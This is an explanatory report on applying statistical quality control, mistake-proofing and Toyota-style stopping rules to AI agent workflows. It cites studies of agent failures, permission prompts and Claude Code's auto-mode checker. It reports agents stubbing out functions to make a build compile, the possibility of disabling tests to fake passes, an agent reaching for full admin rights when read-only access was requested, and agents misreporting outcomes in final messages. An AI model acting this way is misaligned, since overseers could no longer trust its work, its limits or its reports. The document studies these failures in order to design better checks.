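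The general form of the theorem also covers batches whose number of defects varies in other ways. If every day's output contained exactly 30 wrong invoices, a clean sample would mean that all 30 were among the unread invoices, while a sample with five would leave only 25. A sample with many errors suggests many in the remainder only when the daily number of wrong invoices varies more than it would if errors occurred independently at a constant rate. For these invoices, independent errors would give a standard deviation of about 5.4 a day. The manager can test her process by having people read every invoice for a few weeks and comparing the actual standard deviation with that figure.

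The theorem applies to a given error rate p, and a manager who doesn't know p can still estimate it from a sample. When she has just installed the agents, she might think error rates of 1% and 5% equally likely. If the first fifty invoices are all correct, the probability of the lower rate rises to 89%, and she should expect about 14 wrong invoices among the other 950. If four of the fifty are wrong, the higher rate is almost certain, and she should expect about 47. Her estimate for the remaining invoices changes because her estimate of p has changed. Once she has reviewed thousands of invoices, another fifty will hardly change either estimate if the agents' error rate is steady.

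Deming built much of his 1975 paper on a related distinction between counting the units in a given lot and learning about the process that will make future ones. Even a reviewer with a perfect count of today's wrong invoices can't be sure how the agents will do tomorrow.

### The all-or-none rule

If a sample can't separate good batches from bad ones, the manager has to decide from the error rate alone how much to review. Deming's rule for this needs two costs. Let k1 be the cost of reviewing one item and k2 the extra cost of an error that escapes, compared with one that a reviewer catches. Assume for now that reviewers miss nothing. If they read a fraction f of the invoices, the average cost per invoice is

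f × k1 + (1 − f) × p × k2 = p × k2 + f × (k1 − p × k2).

This cost is linear in f, so it is lowest at one end of the range. If p is above k1/k2, the bracket is negative and each additional review saves money, so people should read everything. If p is below k1/k2, they should read nothing.

Suppose that reviewing an invoice costs $4 and that an escape costs $200 on average. The threshold is 4/200, or 2%. For a day's 1,000 invoices, the expected costs are:

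| True error rate | Read none | Read 50 | Sampling plan* | Read all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2,000 | $2,100 | $2,270 | $4,000 |
| 2% | $4,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| 3% | $6,000 | $5,900 | $5,060 | $4,000 |

*Read 50, and read the other 950 if two or more are wrong.

Reviewing a sample is never cheaper than both reviewing everything and reviewing nothing. When 1% of the agent's outputs are faulty, the sampled reviews cost more than they save. At 3%, each review saves more than it costs, so it would be cheaper to review every output.

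SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) works through two of Deming's examples. A television maker tested every integrated circuit it bought, at 30 cents each. Repairing a set with a bad circuit cost $30, so testing them all would save money only if more than 1% were bad. Only 0.015% were, and the company lost almost 30 cents on each test, or nearly $18 on a set with 60 circuits. A department store could check a transaction for 25 cents, and a mistake cost $500 to correct later, so checking every transaction would save money if more than 0.05% were wrong. The actual rate was 0.1%, so the store should have checked them all. Deming's best-known rule thus recommends full inspection for an office task with an error rate one-thirtieth of the invoice agents'.

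The rule transfers to invoices with some difficulty. In the factory version, a final test exposes every bad part before the product leaves, so the company can look up what a repair costs. Nobody runs a final test on the accounts. The manager has to guess what an average escape costs, including the ones that never come to light. If the true figure is $100 instead of $200, the threshold doubles to 4%, and at an error rate of 3% she should read nothing instead of everything. (Imperfect reviewers raise the threshold too, because each review then catches less.)

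The rule also doesn't lower the error rate. At a 3% error rate, full review reduces the daily cost from $6,000 to $4,000. Deming would have had the automation team start by fixing the form that causes 20 of the 30 daily errors. That would cut the error rate to 1%, and the daily cost would be $2,000 without any review.

### Replies to the all-or-none rule

Baudin (2012) remarks that nobody now argues against building quality in, but inspection has survived even in the car industry. The best manufacturers still test every engine before installing it, and people still inspect the paint. He thinks the exceptions to Deming's third point have become more important since Deming wrote, and that Deming failed to distinguish human inspection from automated testing. This is a strong objection for agents' work. If a program can check an invoice's arithmetic for a tenth of a cent, and an arithmetic error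 costs $200, the check pays for itself when more than one invoice in 200,000 has such an error. It should run on every invoice, however good the agents are at arithmetic. A program doesn't get bored, although Deming warned that automatic inspection needs constant watching too.

The all-or-none result extends beyond this simple derivation to a wide class of inspection plans, and even to inspectors who make mistakes, provided those mistakes are independent. But it requires the items to be independent and equally likely to be defective, and the total cost to be a sum of identical costs per item. The manager then learns nothing about the other invoices by reading one, so she faces the same decision a thousand times and has no reason to vary her answer. Each of these conditions can easily fail in office work.

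Each error may cost more when there are many of them. Suppose the accounts department can absorb ten wrong invoices a day at $50 each, but every further one disrupts the monthly close and costs $400. At an error rate of 3%, reviewing one more invoice saves $12 on average while more than ten errors a day are getting through, but only $1.50 once ten or fewer are. If each review costs $4, she should have people read about two thirds of the invoices (ignoring day-to-day variation).

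Invoices also differ in how likely they are to contain errors. An overall error rate of 3% might combine a rate of 11% on 200 invoices from new suppliers with a rate of 1% on 800 from established ones. If the manager treats them as a single batch, the rule requires full review, which costs $4,000. If she applies the rule to each group separately, her staff read only the 200, and the day costs $2,400, including the cost of the eight errors left in the other 800. Her staff read a fifth of the output, as they might with a large sample, but they inspect all of one group and none of the other.

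The most serious difficulty is an error rate that changes. For the agents whose error rate jumps from 1% to 20% on one day in ten, applying the rule to the average of 2.9% would mean having people read everything, at $4,000 a day. Reading nothing would cost $5,800. The plan of fifty invoices costs about $2,440, because a sample now reveals a good deal about the rest of its batch. After a rejection, the other 950 invoices contain about 110 wrong ones on average, compared with fewer than ten after an acceptance. Even a manager who knew every morning what kind of day it would be could only reduce the cost to $2,200.

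Girshick's *Sampling Inspection Plans for Continuous Production* (1948) describes plans, similar to Dodge's continuous sampling plan, that are meant to limit the average outgoing error rate whether or not the process is in control. Course notes from the University of Rhode Island recommend no inspection when a supplier's process is stable and has met its quality requirements, full inspection when a part is critical, and sampling in most other cases.

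Deming's position was closer to this than his slogans suggest. He extended the rule to processes whose error rate varies a little. If the agents' error rate drifts between 0.5% and 1.5%, for example, it never crosses the 2% threshold, so the rule gives the same answer every day. He treated separately what he called a state of chaos, in which nobody can predict the quality of the next batch. SPC for Excel cautions that "no inspection" still means inspecting enough to know that the supplier's process is in statistical control.

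If the error rate stays at 1%, reading fifty invoices a day as a precaution costs the manager only $100 a day more than reading none. If a new version of the model raised the error rate to 9%, missed errors would cost $18,000 a day until she switched to full review at $4,000 a day. Learning of the change one day sooner would save her $14,000, enough to pay for 140 days of sampling.

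## The case for designing quality into agent workflows

Deming told managers to improve the process, but the team behind the invoice agents can't tell from that advice what to change first. Shigeo Shingo, an industrial engineer who worked with Toyota, had a more practical method. He separated errors from the defects they cause. A worker who forgets a part has made an error, but the product becomes defective only if nobody notices and fixes the error before the product moves on.

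### Source inspection and mistake-proofing

Source inspection means checking the conditions that lead to errors, before or during the work, instead of checking the product afterwards. Mistake-proofing, or poka-yoke, means arranging the work so that an error is impossible or shows at once. In Shingo's best-known example, workers assembling a small switch sometimes left out one of its two springs. He had them put two springs in a dish before starting each switch, so a spring left in the dish meant the switch was missing one. This method checked every switch and cost almost nothing. Shingo saw little value in sampling, which he thought made inspection cheaper without reducing defects.

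Both ideas apply fairly directly to the invoice agents. For the supplier's form with two dates, an instruction to "enter the date" is ambiguous. A precise specification would name the field to use and require the agent to refer the invoice to a person if that field is empty. A program could also check that each invoice has a known supplier, an order number and a legible total before an agent starts on it, which is source inspection in Shingo's sense.

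Restricting what a tool accepts is the closest equivalent of mistake-proofing. The payment tool could accept only a supplier number and look up the bank account itself. An agent then couldn't send money to an account printed on a forged invoice, because the tool would have no field for an account number. A fraudster would have to get the supplier's record changed, so a person still needs to review new bank details. A check after each step works like the dish. After the agent enters the lines of an invoice, a program adds them up and compares the sum with the printed total.

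Reversible actions allow more time to catch an error before it does harm, though they don't prevent errors. If the agents save entries as drafts and the system holds payments until evening, a clerk who spots a wrong payment at four o'clock only has to cancel it.

The team can also write its tests before the agents do any work. It might collect 200 past invoices, including difficult ones, with entries the accountants have confirmed, and require the agents to match those entries before any new instruction or model goes live. To write such tests, the accountants have to agree on what "the right account" means, which is the kind of definition Deming wanted from managers.

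### How errors add up over many steps

Processing an invoice takes an agent a handful of steps, but closing the month's accounts might take a hundred, and one wrong step can spoil the result. If each step goes wrong with probability e, independently of the others, the probability that all m steps are right is (1 − e)^m. At e = 1%, an agent completes ten steps correctly 90% of the time, but a hundred steps only 37% of the time.

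Now add a check after every step that catches and repairs a share r of the errors. A step stays wrong only if the agent makes an error, which has probability e, and the check fails to put it right, which has probability 1 − r. The probability of a correct task becomes

(1 − e(1 − r))^m.

| Share of step errors caught and repaired | 100 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 61% | 8% |
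| 80% | 82% | 37% |
| 95% | 95% | 78% |
| 99% | 99% | 95% |

If an agent takes m steps, has a small probability e of making an error at each step, and a check repairs a fraction r of those errors, the agent's chance of success is about exp(−m × e × (1 − r)). A check that repairs 80% of errors therefore lets the agent take about five times as many steps with the same chance of success.

A reviewer who repaired 80% of the individual errors at the end would get the same 82%. Early checks are better when later steps depend on earlier ones. In a run of 100 steps that fails, the first error comes at about step 42 on average, and the agent builds the other 58 steps on it. If the reviewer can't repair errors, but recognises 80% of the bad runs and sends them back to the start, a task takes 203 steps on average, and only 74% of the runs she accepts are right. With step checks, the agent takes about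 101 steps and gets 82% right, but this requires a hundred checks instead of two.

The formula depends heavily on the assumption that errors are independent. If 1% of runs went wrong at every step and the rest were perfect, the average step would still be wrong 1% of the time, but 99% of tasks would succeed. The 37% figure is therefore too pessimistic if errors cluster. Assuming independence may also overstate the benefit of repeated checks. If one check repairs 80% of errors, adding a second, independent check that does the same would raise the success rate over 100 steps from 82% to 96%. The second check would not help if it missed the same errors as the first, as it may when the same model does the work and both checks.

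### A million moves without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes the most extreme test of this approach. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A model working alone with an error rate of one in 1,000 moves would almost certainly fail.

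The researchers gave each move to a separate call to a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini. The call received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move with the position that followed. The system repeated the call until one answer had three more votes than any other. If the right answer competes with a single wrong one, the right answer reaches a lead of k votes first with probability

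1 / (1 + (e/(1 − e))^k).

If each vote has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, requiring a two-vote lead at every move would give a 35% chance of finishing the puzzle without an error, and a three-vote lead would give 99.9%. The system made every move correctly. It needed at least three model calls per move, but the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves. Voting on longer stretches of work is much less efficient, because independent attempts at a hundred steps rarely agree on every step.

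The system also rejected answers that were too long or in the wrong format. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten. A bad format often meant that the model's reasoning had gone wrong too, so a program that repaired malformed answers let more errors through than one that rejected them. The main benefit of rejection was fewer moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. Meyerson and colleagues expected one or two such moves at most if errors were independent, but they saw many more without strict rejection. One move still took 18 rounds of voting.

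Strict formats can also cause failures. In *MASLab* (2025), a comparison of multi-agent systems, format errors made up more than half of one system's failures on two of three sets of test questions. That test used a small model, and the format errors left the system without a final answer, whereas Meyerson's system prompted its model again.

The puzzle suits the method unusually well. Every position has one correct move, the researchers supplied the strategy, and a short conventional program could have solved it, as they acknowledge. Voting also works only if the right answer is more likely than any wrong one. On the invoice form with two dates, the agents keep choosing the wrong one, so the team has to correct the instruction first, because more votes would only make the wrong date more likely to win.

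### Errors that pass between agents

Companies often split a task among several agents with different roles, and each handover is another place where an error can go unnoticed. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports that Cemri and colleagues (2025) studied why such systems fail by sorting 1,642 records of runs, from seven software frameworks, into 14 kinds of failure. These fall into three groups: flaws in system design, agents working at cross purposes, and poor verification of the result. A workflow can include checks for each group, covering the specification each agent receives, the handovers between agents, and the criteria for calling the work finished. *The Ineliminable Anchor* adds that checking every component can't replace checking the whole, since components that each work as designed can still fail together.

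*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives an example of poor verification in a forecasting system whose agents worked in sequence. The later agents settled on a confident probability without checking that the earlier ones had supplied any substantial evidence.

An early version of Cemri's study covered five frameworks and 150 tasks, and according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), better role definitions and coordination did not solve the problem by themselves. The study also concluded, as *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes it, that better underlying models "will be insufficient to address the full taxonomy" of failures.

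Better models do seem to help, though. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the same categories to agents that investigate faults, and one of its three models, Gemini 3 Flash, failed less often than the others in nearly every respect. The paper also found that verification failures strongly predicted failure of the whole task. This finding supports checks less than it seems to, because one type of verification failure is approving a wrong output, which can only happen when the output is already wrong.

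### Rewriting Bun

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a much larger job, in which agents translated 535,496 lines of Bun, a program that runs and packages JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the model the agents used, so he is not a neutral source.

His reason for the rewrite was itself a form of mistake-proofing. In Zig, programmers have to remember to release each piece of memory exactly once, and Bun's kept forgetting or doing it twice, despite careful review and constant testing. Rust releases memory automatically, and its compiler refuses to build many programs that contain such mistakes. (About 4% of the new code is in blocks marked as exempt from some of these rules.)

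Sumner first spent about three hours with the model, Claude, writing a guide to translating each pattern. He then had agents work out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory, and tried the workflow on three of the 1,448 files. For each file, one agent wrote the translation, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewing agents saw only the changes, not the first agent's reasoning.

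When something went wrong, he usually changed the workflow instead of the code. At first the agents undid one another's work with commands that shelve or discard recent changes, so he banned those commands. Later, when he asked them to get the code to compile, they replaced difficult functions with empty ones. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the agents stopped emptying functions within a few hours.

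The main safeguard was a set of tests that the Bun team had written before the port began. They were in TypeScript and tested Bun from the outside, so they could run on the new version unchanged. On one version of Linux, 60,624 tests made nearly 1.4 million comparisons between actual and expected results. Within two days of the first full run, the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23. Sumner merged the new code only after every test passed on all six platforms. He also made sure that the tests were actually running, since an agent can make a test appear to pass by disabling it.

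Even so, the new version had 19 known regressions, things that had worked before and now didn't. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, one line added a file to a list inside a debugging check. Zig always ran the line, but Rust drops such checks from the version that users receive, so the feature worked in debugging builds and sometimes broke for users. Elsewhere, an agent left a placeholder of 64 where the original had used a block size of 2,048 or more. This cut the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that some real projects exceeded.

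Nineteen regressions is a small number for a change of this size, but it includes only those found by July, about eight weeks after the merge. The code had been used plenty by then. Willison (2026), an independent developer, found traces of the Rust version in the copy of Claude Code on his own computer, which supports Sumner's claim that Claude Code's users were already running it.

It is harder to say how much of the success was due to the tests, because nobody ran the port without them. They were certainly a large head start. Sumner puts the cost of the port at about $165,000 at list prices and compares it with a year's work for three engineers, but neither figure includes the years of work that went into the tests. The old program also made it clear what was correct in most cases, since the new one only had to do the same. An agent writing a program that nobody has written before has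 no such reference.

### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify that each step follows from the ones before it. This check is stricter than any test suite because a Lean proof covers every case to which the theorem applies, while a test tries only particular cases.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results, under the title *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and warned that results without a Lean version could contain errors. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*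 (2026).

OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. One had a sign error that invalidated an argument, and the other two relied on the construction it affected, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). An early error in an agent's run can spoil the later steps in the same way. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. The three withdrawals are about 0.4% of the total, but that isn't a reliable error rate, because hardly anyone could have read more than a few of the papers in a day.

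Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but he worries about the proofs that Lean hasn't checked. Alex Townsend of Cornell told Retraction Watch that OpenAI should have announced the verified results first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Readers would have lost little, since the other manuscripts could have followed as their Lean versions were finished.

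Lean verifies the formal proof but doesn't check whether it matches the written one. OpenAI's proof from the month before, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, came with a Lean version. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge showed that the Lean version does not follow the written paper. At one point the paper claims a stronger estimate than the one Lean verified, so the verification doesn't guarantee that the paper is right. The mismatch is probably not fatal. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. The invoice team would have a similar problem if a program confirmed that the entries in the accounts add up but didn't compare them with the invoices.

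A Lean check can't test some requirements, such as whether a valid proof cites earlier work properly or is of interest to anyone. OpenAI had its model write a Lean version of every argument in an earlier release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, but experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used existing ideas without citing them properly. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 of the October manuscripts in his own field and found only seven relevant, according to Infobae.

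Formal checking used to be so laborious that mathematicians rarely attempted it for new work, but models are making it much easier. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI said its model spent about 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes solution and 17 on formalising and verifying it. If those figures are typical, verification adds about a fifth to the time. Readers still have to check that the formal statement is the one they care about.

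### What checks cost and what they miss

Few tasks come with anything like Bun's tests or a language such as Lean, and even tests can be faulty. A check needs a specification, and for much office work nobody has written one. A program can't classify a client dinner as marketing or travel until the accountants have decided on a rule, and if they choose a bad one, the program will apply it to every invoice.

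Checks also take effort to build. Suppose one takes $1,000 of an engineer's time to write, and an escape still costs $200. A check that removes the 20 daily date errors saves $4,000 a day and pays for itself within hours. But if the other ten daily errors have 200 separate causes, each appearing about once every 20 working days, a check against one of them saves $10 a day and takes 100 working days to pay for itself. If that check also wrongly holds up three good invoices a day, and a person spends $4 of time on each, it loses money every day. For work that a company does only once, even a good check may not be worth building.

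The most awkward limit is that designers can only write checks for errors they have thought of. If checks caught every foreseen error, but a fifth of all step errors were of kinds nobody foresaw, the success rate over 100 steps would stay at 82% however many checks the team added. Sumner's tests covered years of known problems, but they still didn't catch the missing line because it disappeared only in the version for users. His team has since added fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to find ones that break it. The fuzzing ran Bun's parsers (the parts that read code and data files) 100 billion times and led to about 15 fixes. Fuzzing can find errors that nobody predicted, but mainly those with obvious symptoms, such as crashes. A wrong account code doesn't crash anything, so the invoice team will probably learn of a new kind of coding error only when a person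 reads an invoice that has already passed every check.

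## Stopping work when something goes wrong

An error can pass every check and still leave signs that the work isn't going normally. For example, the agent may be unable to find a supplier, or may have tried to save the same entry four times. Toyota built much of its production system on stopping work when such signs appear. It calls this practice jidoka, which it loosely translates as "automation with a human touch".

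### From the loom to the assembly line

The idea came from weaving. A power loom passes a crosswise thread, the weft, through lengthwise threads, the warp. If the weft breaks and the loom keeps running, the cloth it makes from then on has no weft. In 1896, Sakichi Toyoda, the founder of the Toyota group, developed a device that stopped the loom when the weft broke. Toyota's *The Inventions and Ideas of Sakichi Toyoda* describes a similar device for broken warp threads. The Lean Enterprise Institute's *Toyoda, Sakichi (1867-1930)* points out that one operator could then tend several looms, because nobody had to watch each one for broken threads.

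Baudin (2015), in *Jidoka isn't just about stop and fix*, notes that Toyoda's Type-G loom of 1924 not only stopped when something went wrong but also changed its own shuttles, so it needed less help during normal operation. Toyota also insists that people do a job thoroughly by hand and learn what an abnormality looks like before they build a machine to detect it.

Taiichi Ohno, whom Toyota credits with laying the foundations of its production system, was the first manager of its Kamigo engine plant. *TPS and Jidoka*, an interview with a Toyota veteran who helped start the plant, describes Kamigo as Toyota's first automated plant and a pioneer of jidoka. On an assembly line, where people do most of the work, a worker has to notice a problem and pull a cord.

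### An andon call

Suppose a worker can't tighten a bolt. She pulls the cord, and the andon, a display board above the line, lights up to show where the trouble is. Her team leader has to reach her within her job cycle, the time she has for her task on each car. At the NUMMI plant in California, a job cycle was about a minute.

The line keeps moving while they look at the bolt. Shook (2010) explains in *How to Change a Culture* that the line stops only when it reaches a fixed position, and only if the team leader has decided to let it. The line never stops if they fix the bolt in time, and if they can't, the other workers have at least finished what they were doing.

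Then they look for the cause. The usual method is the "five whys", asking why until the answer is something they can change. Perhaps the bolt won't tighten because its thread is damaged, and the thread is damaged because of how the bolts are packed in their box. A new bolt fixes this car, but they need a better box to prevent another call for the same problem.

### What managers changed at NUMMI

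In 1984, NUMMI, a joint venture between General Motors and Toyota, reopened GM's closed plant at Fremont. Under GM, absenteeism there had often exceeded 20%, and the plant had made some of the company's worst cars. According to *Faster, Better, Cheaper in the History of Manufacturing*, the plant's most important rule under GM was never to stop the line, and a separate department checked quality after production.

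Toyota wanted to install the cord. Shook, whom Toyota had hired to work on the venture, recalls GM colleagues asking, "You intend to give these workers the right to stop the line?" Toyota replied that they would be obliged to stop it whenever they found a problem. By Shook's account, the plant kept the same workers, and within a year its quality went from GM's worst to its best and absenteeism fell to 2%.

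Besides installing the cord, which was the easy part, the managers had to provide enough team leaders to answer every call within a minute, and train them to ask about the problem instead of looking for someone to blame. Trainees who visited Toyota's plant in Japan said that at home they were used to being asked who had caused a problem. The managers also promised to treat layoffs as a last resort, and kept the promise in the late 1980s when sales fell so far that the plant had several hundred more workers than it needed. Workers could therefore expose a problem without fearing for their jobs.

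Shook saw what happens without these changes at another American carmaker's plant near Detroit in 1995. A worker attached the wrong part to a car and noticed as the car moved away. A red button about 30 paces away would have shut down the whole line and brought a supervisor, who would probably have been angry. The worker did nothing, and the car went on with the wrong part.

NUMMI is weak evidence for the effect of the cord alone, because Toyota changed much else at the same time and because Shook was part of the project. Lean Blog's *NPR Story on the End of the Line at NUMMI* (2010) also credits the new management system, and says most, but not all, of the workers were the same.

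### When an agent should stop

An agent doesn't fear its supervisor, but somebody has to define what counts as an abnormality and who answers the call. For the invoice agents, the rules might look like this:

| Abnormality | Example | Who responds |
|---|---|---|
| Failed check | The lines don't add up to the printed total | A clerk |
| Repeated retries | The accounts system has refused the same entry three times | The engineer |
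| Exceeded budget | The agent has made 60 tool calls on an invoice that normally takes eight | The engineer |
| Missing information | There is no order number | A clerk, who can ask the supplier |
| Action outside the task | The agent tries to change a supplier's bank details | The manager |

The team can set the limits for retries and tool calls from records of ordinary runs, much as a control chart sets limits for a machine.

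Anthropic's Claude Code has stopping rules in its "auto mode", in which a separate model checks risky actions before they happen. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which someone asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control. The checker blocked it. After a block, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, control returns to the user. If no user is present, the program ends the run, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

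Stopping an agent can disrupt much less work than stopping an assembly line. Invoices don't depend on one another as cars on a line do, so the agent can set one aside and start the next. The likely cause of a problem should determine how much work stops. If one invoice has no order number, only that invoice has to wait. If five invoices from one supplier fail in the same way, the program should hold everything from that supplier. If every supplier's invoices start failing after a model upgrade, it should hold the whole queue.

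The saved record has to let a person understand the problem and let the agent resume without repeating completed work. It should include the invoice, the versions of the model and instructions, the results of each tool call, and the actions already completed. The list of completed actions matters most when money is involved, because an agent that restarts from the beginning may pay a supplier twice. The equivalent of a fixed-position stop is a point between complete steps, where no entry is half-written. Developers already save much of this information for code. The data in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) came from a logging tool that stores prompts, responses and tool calls, and links them to the resulting code changes.

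Suppose a clerk supplies the missing order number and releases the invoice. Somebody still has to find out why it was missing. Perhaps the number was on the second page, and the scanning tool passes on only the first. The engineer can change the setting, rerun the held invoices, and add one of them to the tests. The agents should resume work on invoices of that kind only after these steps are done. According to the Lean Enterprise Institute, NUMMI expected workers and the managers who answered their calls to find a countermeasure together. If the clerks and the engineers work in different departments, the manager will have to arrange for them to do the same.

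### How often agents ask and people interrupt

Most of the evidence on how often agents stop comes from programming. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. New users interrupted in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. (A turn is the stretch of work that follows one prompt.)

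Baumann and colleagues, at Stanford, studied nearly 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%. Users therefore interrupted Claude more often than it stopped to ask, the reverse of what Anthropic found, and the researchers remark that agent stops were much rarer than Anthropic had reported. The two studies covered different groups of users and may have defined a stop differently. When Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for its stops, 21% were to gather diagnostic information or test results, which another researcher might not count as asking for clarification, and only 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request.

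Users in the Stanford data also corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. The agent should not have asked a question first in every case, since people often discover what they want by seeing something else. But Anthropic found that 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections, some of which the agent might have obtained earlier by asking a good question.

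More questions would help only if they were the right ones. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) had a model play 44 kinds of user, each asking computer-using agents for the same tasks in their own words. The nine agents asked 609 questions, but only 24% were about a requirement the user had left out. Task completion fell with these less exact requests, and requiring GPT-6 Astra to ask a question was not enough to make up the loss. *CONTRA* (2026) describes the same difficulty in coding, where models that decide for themselves when to ask often miss necessary questions, while an earlier method that compares several versions of a program asks many unnecessary ones.

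The way developers score agents may discourage them from stopping. Li and colleagues examined 343 failed runs on tasks such as sending an offer or booking a stay. In 138 of them, the agent had correctly stopped because the user wanted a draft or a chance to review, but the automatic checker counted the stop as a failure. A developer who chooses models by such scores favors agents that don't stop when they should, an effect similar to that of Fremont's rule against stopping the line.

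### Permission prompts

Some products stop before every risky action and ask the user to approve it. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of these prompts, up from 93% in Anthropic's earlier post. An experiment by the company suggests that people barely read the prompts, though the approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the actions are harmless.

Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode's checker blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own code, and Anthropic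 was testing its own product, but these limitations don't easily explain such a large gap.

In August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default on most of its individual and team plans. Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

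People seem to pay attention to some requests. Users reject 39% of Claude Code's plans. Plans involve taste as well as safety, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable, but a single plan gives the user a real decision to make, whereas by the fiftieth command of the afternoon they mostly want to get on with their work. The manager would probably learn more from a clerk who approves a new way of handling a supplier's invoices than from one who approves each entry.

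### How often an alarm is right

An alarm can be accurate by most standards and still be wrong most of the time. Suppose a program raises an alarm on 90% of the faulty invoice runs and on 5% of the sound ones. With 3% of runs faulty, 1,000 invoices include 30 bad ones, of which the alarm catches 27. It also goes off on about 48 or 49 of the 970 good ones. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a run is faulty when the alarm has gone off:

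(0.90 × 0.03) / (0.90 × 0.03 + 0.05 × 0.97) = 0.027/0.0755, or about 36%.

The share of correct alarms depends heavily on how common faults are:

| Faulty runs | Alarm on 5% of sound runs | Alarm on 1% of sound runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67% | 91% |
| 3% | 36% | 74% |
| 1% | 15% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 8% |

Catching more faults hardly improves how often the alarm is right. An alarm that caught all 30 bad invoices would still be right only 38% of the time, because most of the runs it flagged would be sound. Improving built-in quality also makes the alarm right less often. If the engineer fixes the form with two dates and the error rate drops from 3% to 1%, the same alarm will be right only 15% of the time, and the clerks may conclude that it has stopped working.

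Alarms that are right 36% of the time are worth answering if the clerks find every error they are shown. At the earlier figures of $4 for a review and $200 for an escape, answering about 75 alarms costs $302 a day and saves $5,400 by stopping 27 errors. The savings would cover the cost of the reviews even if only 2% of the alarms were right. But a clerk who has just dismissed ten false alarms may not look closely at the next one. If the clerks caught errors only as often as Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, they would stop about four of the 27.

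One remedy for this alarm fatigue is to check each alarm again before it reaches a person. Auto mode first uses a quick filter that errs towards blocking, then has the model reason more carefully about whatever the filter flagged. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the second stage cut false alarms from 8.5% of ordinary actions to 0.4%. Assuming one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the share of alarms that are correct would rise from about 1% to 17%. But the second stage also let more dangerous actions through. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, the share missed rose from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true share after both stages could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

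Keeping most false alarms from reaching a person also helps. When auto mode blocks a harmless action, the agent usually finds another route, so the mistake leads to one retry. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session of 1,000 harmless actions would have about four blocks, well below the twenty needed to call in the user. The invoice team could likewise combine alarms with the same cause, so that twenty invoices with the same date problem produce one call. It should also record how often each trigger catches a real problem, and tighten or drop those that rarely do.

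### Errors that raise no alarm

A machine can easily detect a broken thread, but many of an agent's errors look like ordinary work, and the agent may have no sign that anything is wrong, as on the form with two dates. Baumann and colleagues found that agents rarely signal uncertainty, and that users usually find errors only by inspecting the output. Li and colleagues found that in 75 of the 205 failed action runs that weren't correct stops, the agent's final message misreported what had happened.

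So the decision to stop shouldn't depend only on the agent's judgement. A program can count retries and tool calls whether or not the agent detects a problem, and it can check the accounts for the entry instead of relying on the agent's message. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from auto mode's checker so that they can't lead it to approve an action. The checker still makes mistakes. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action.

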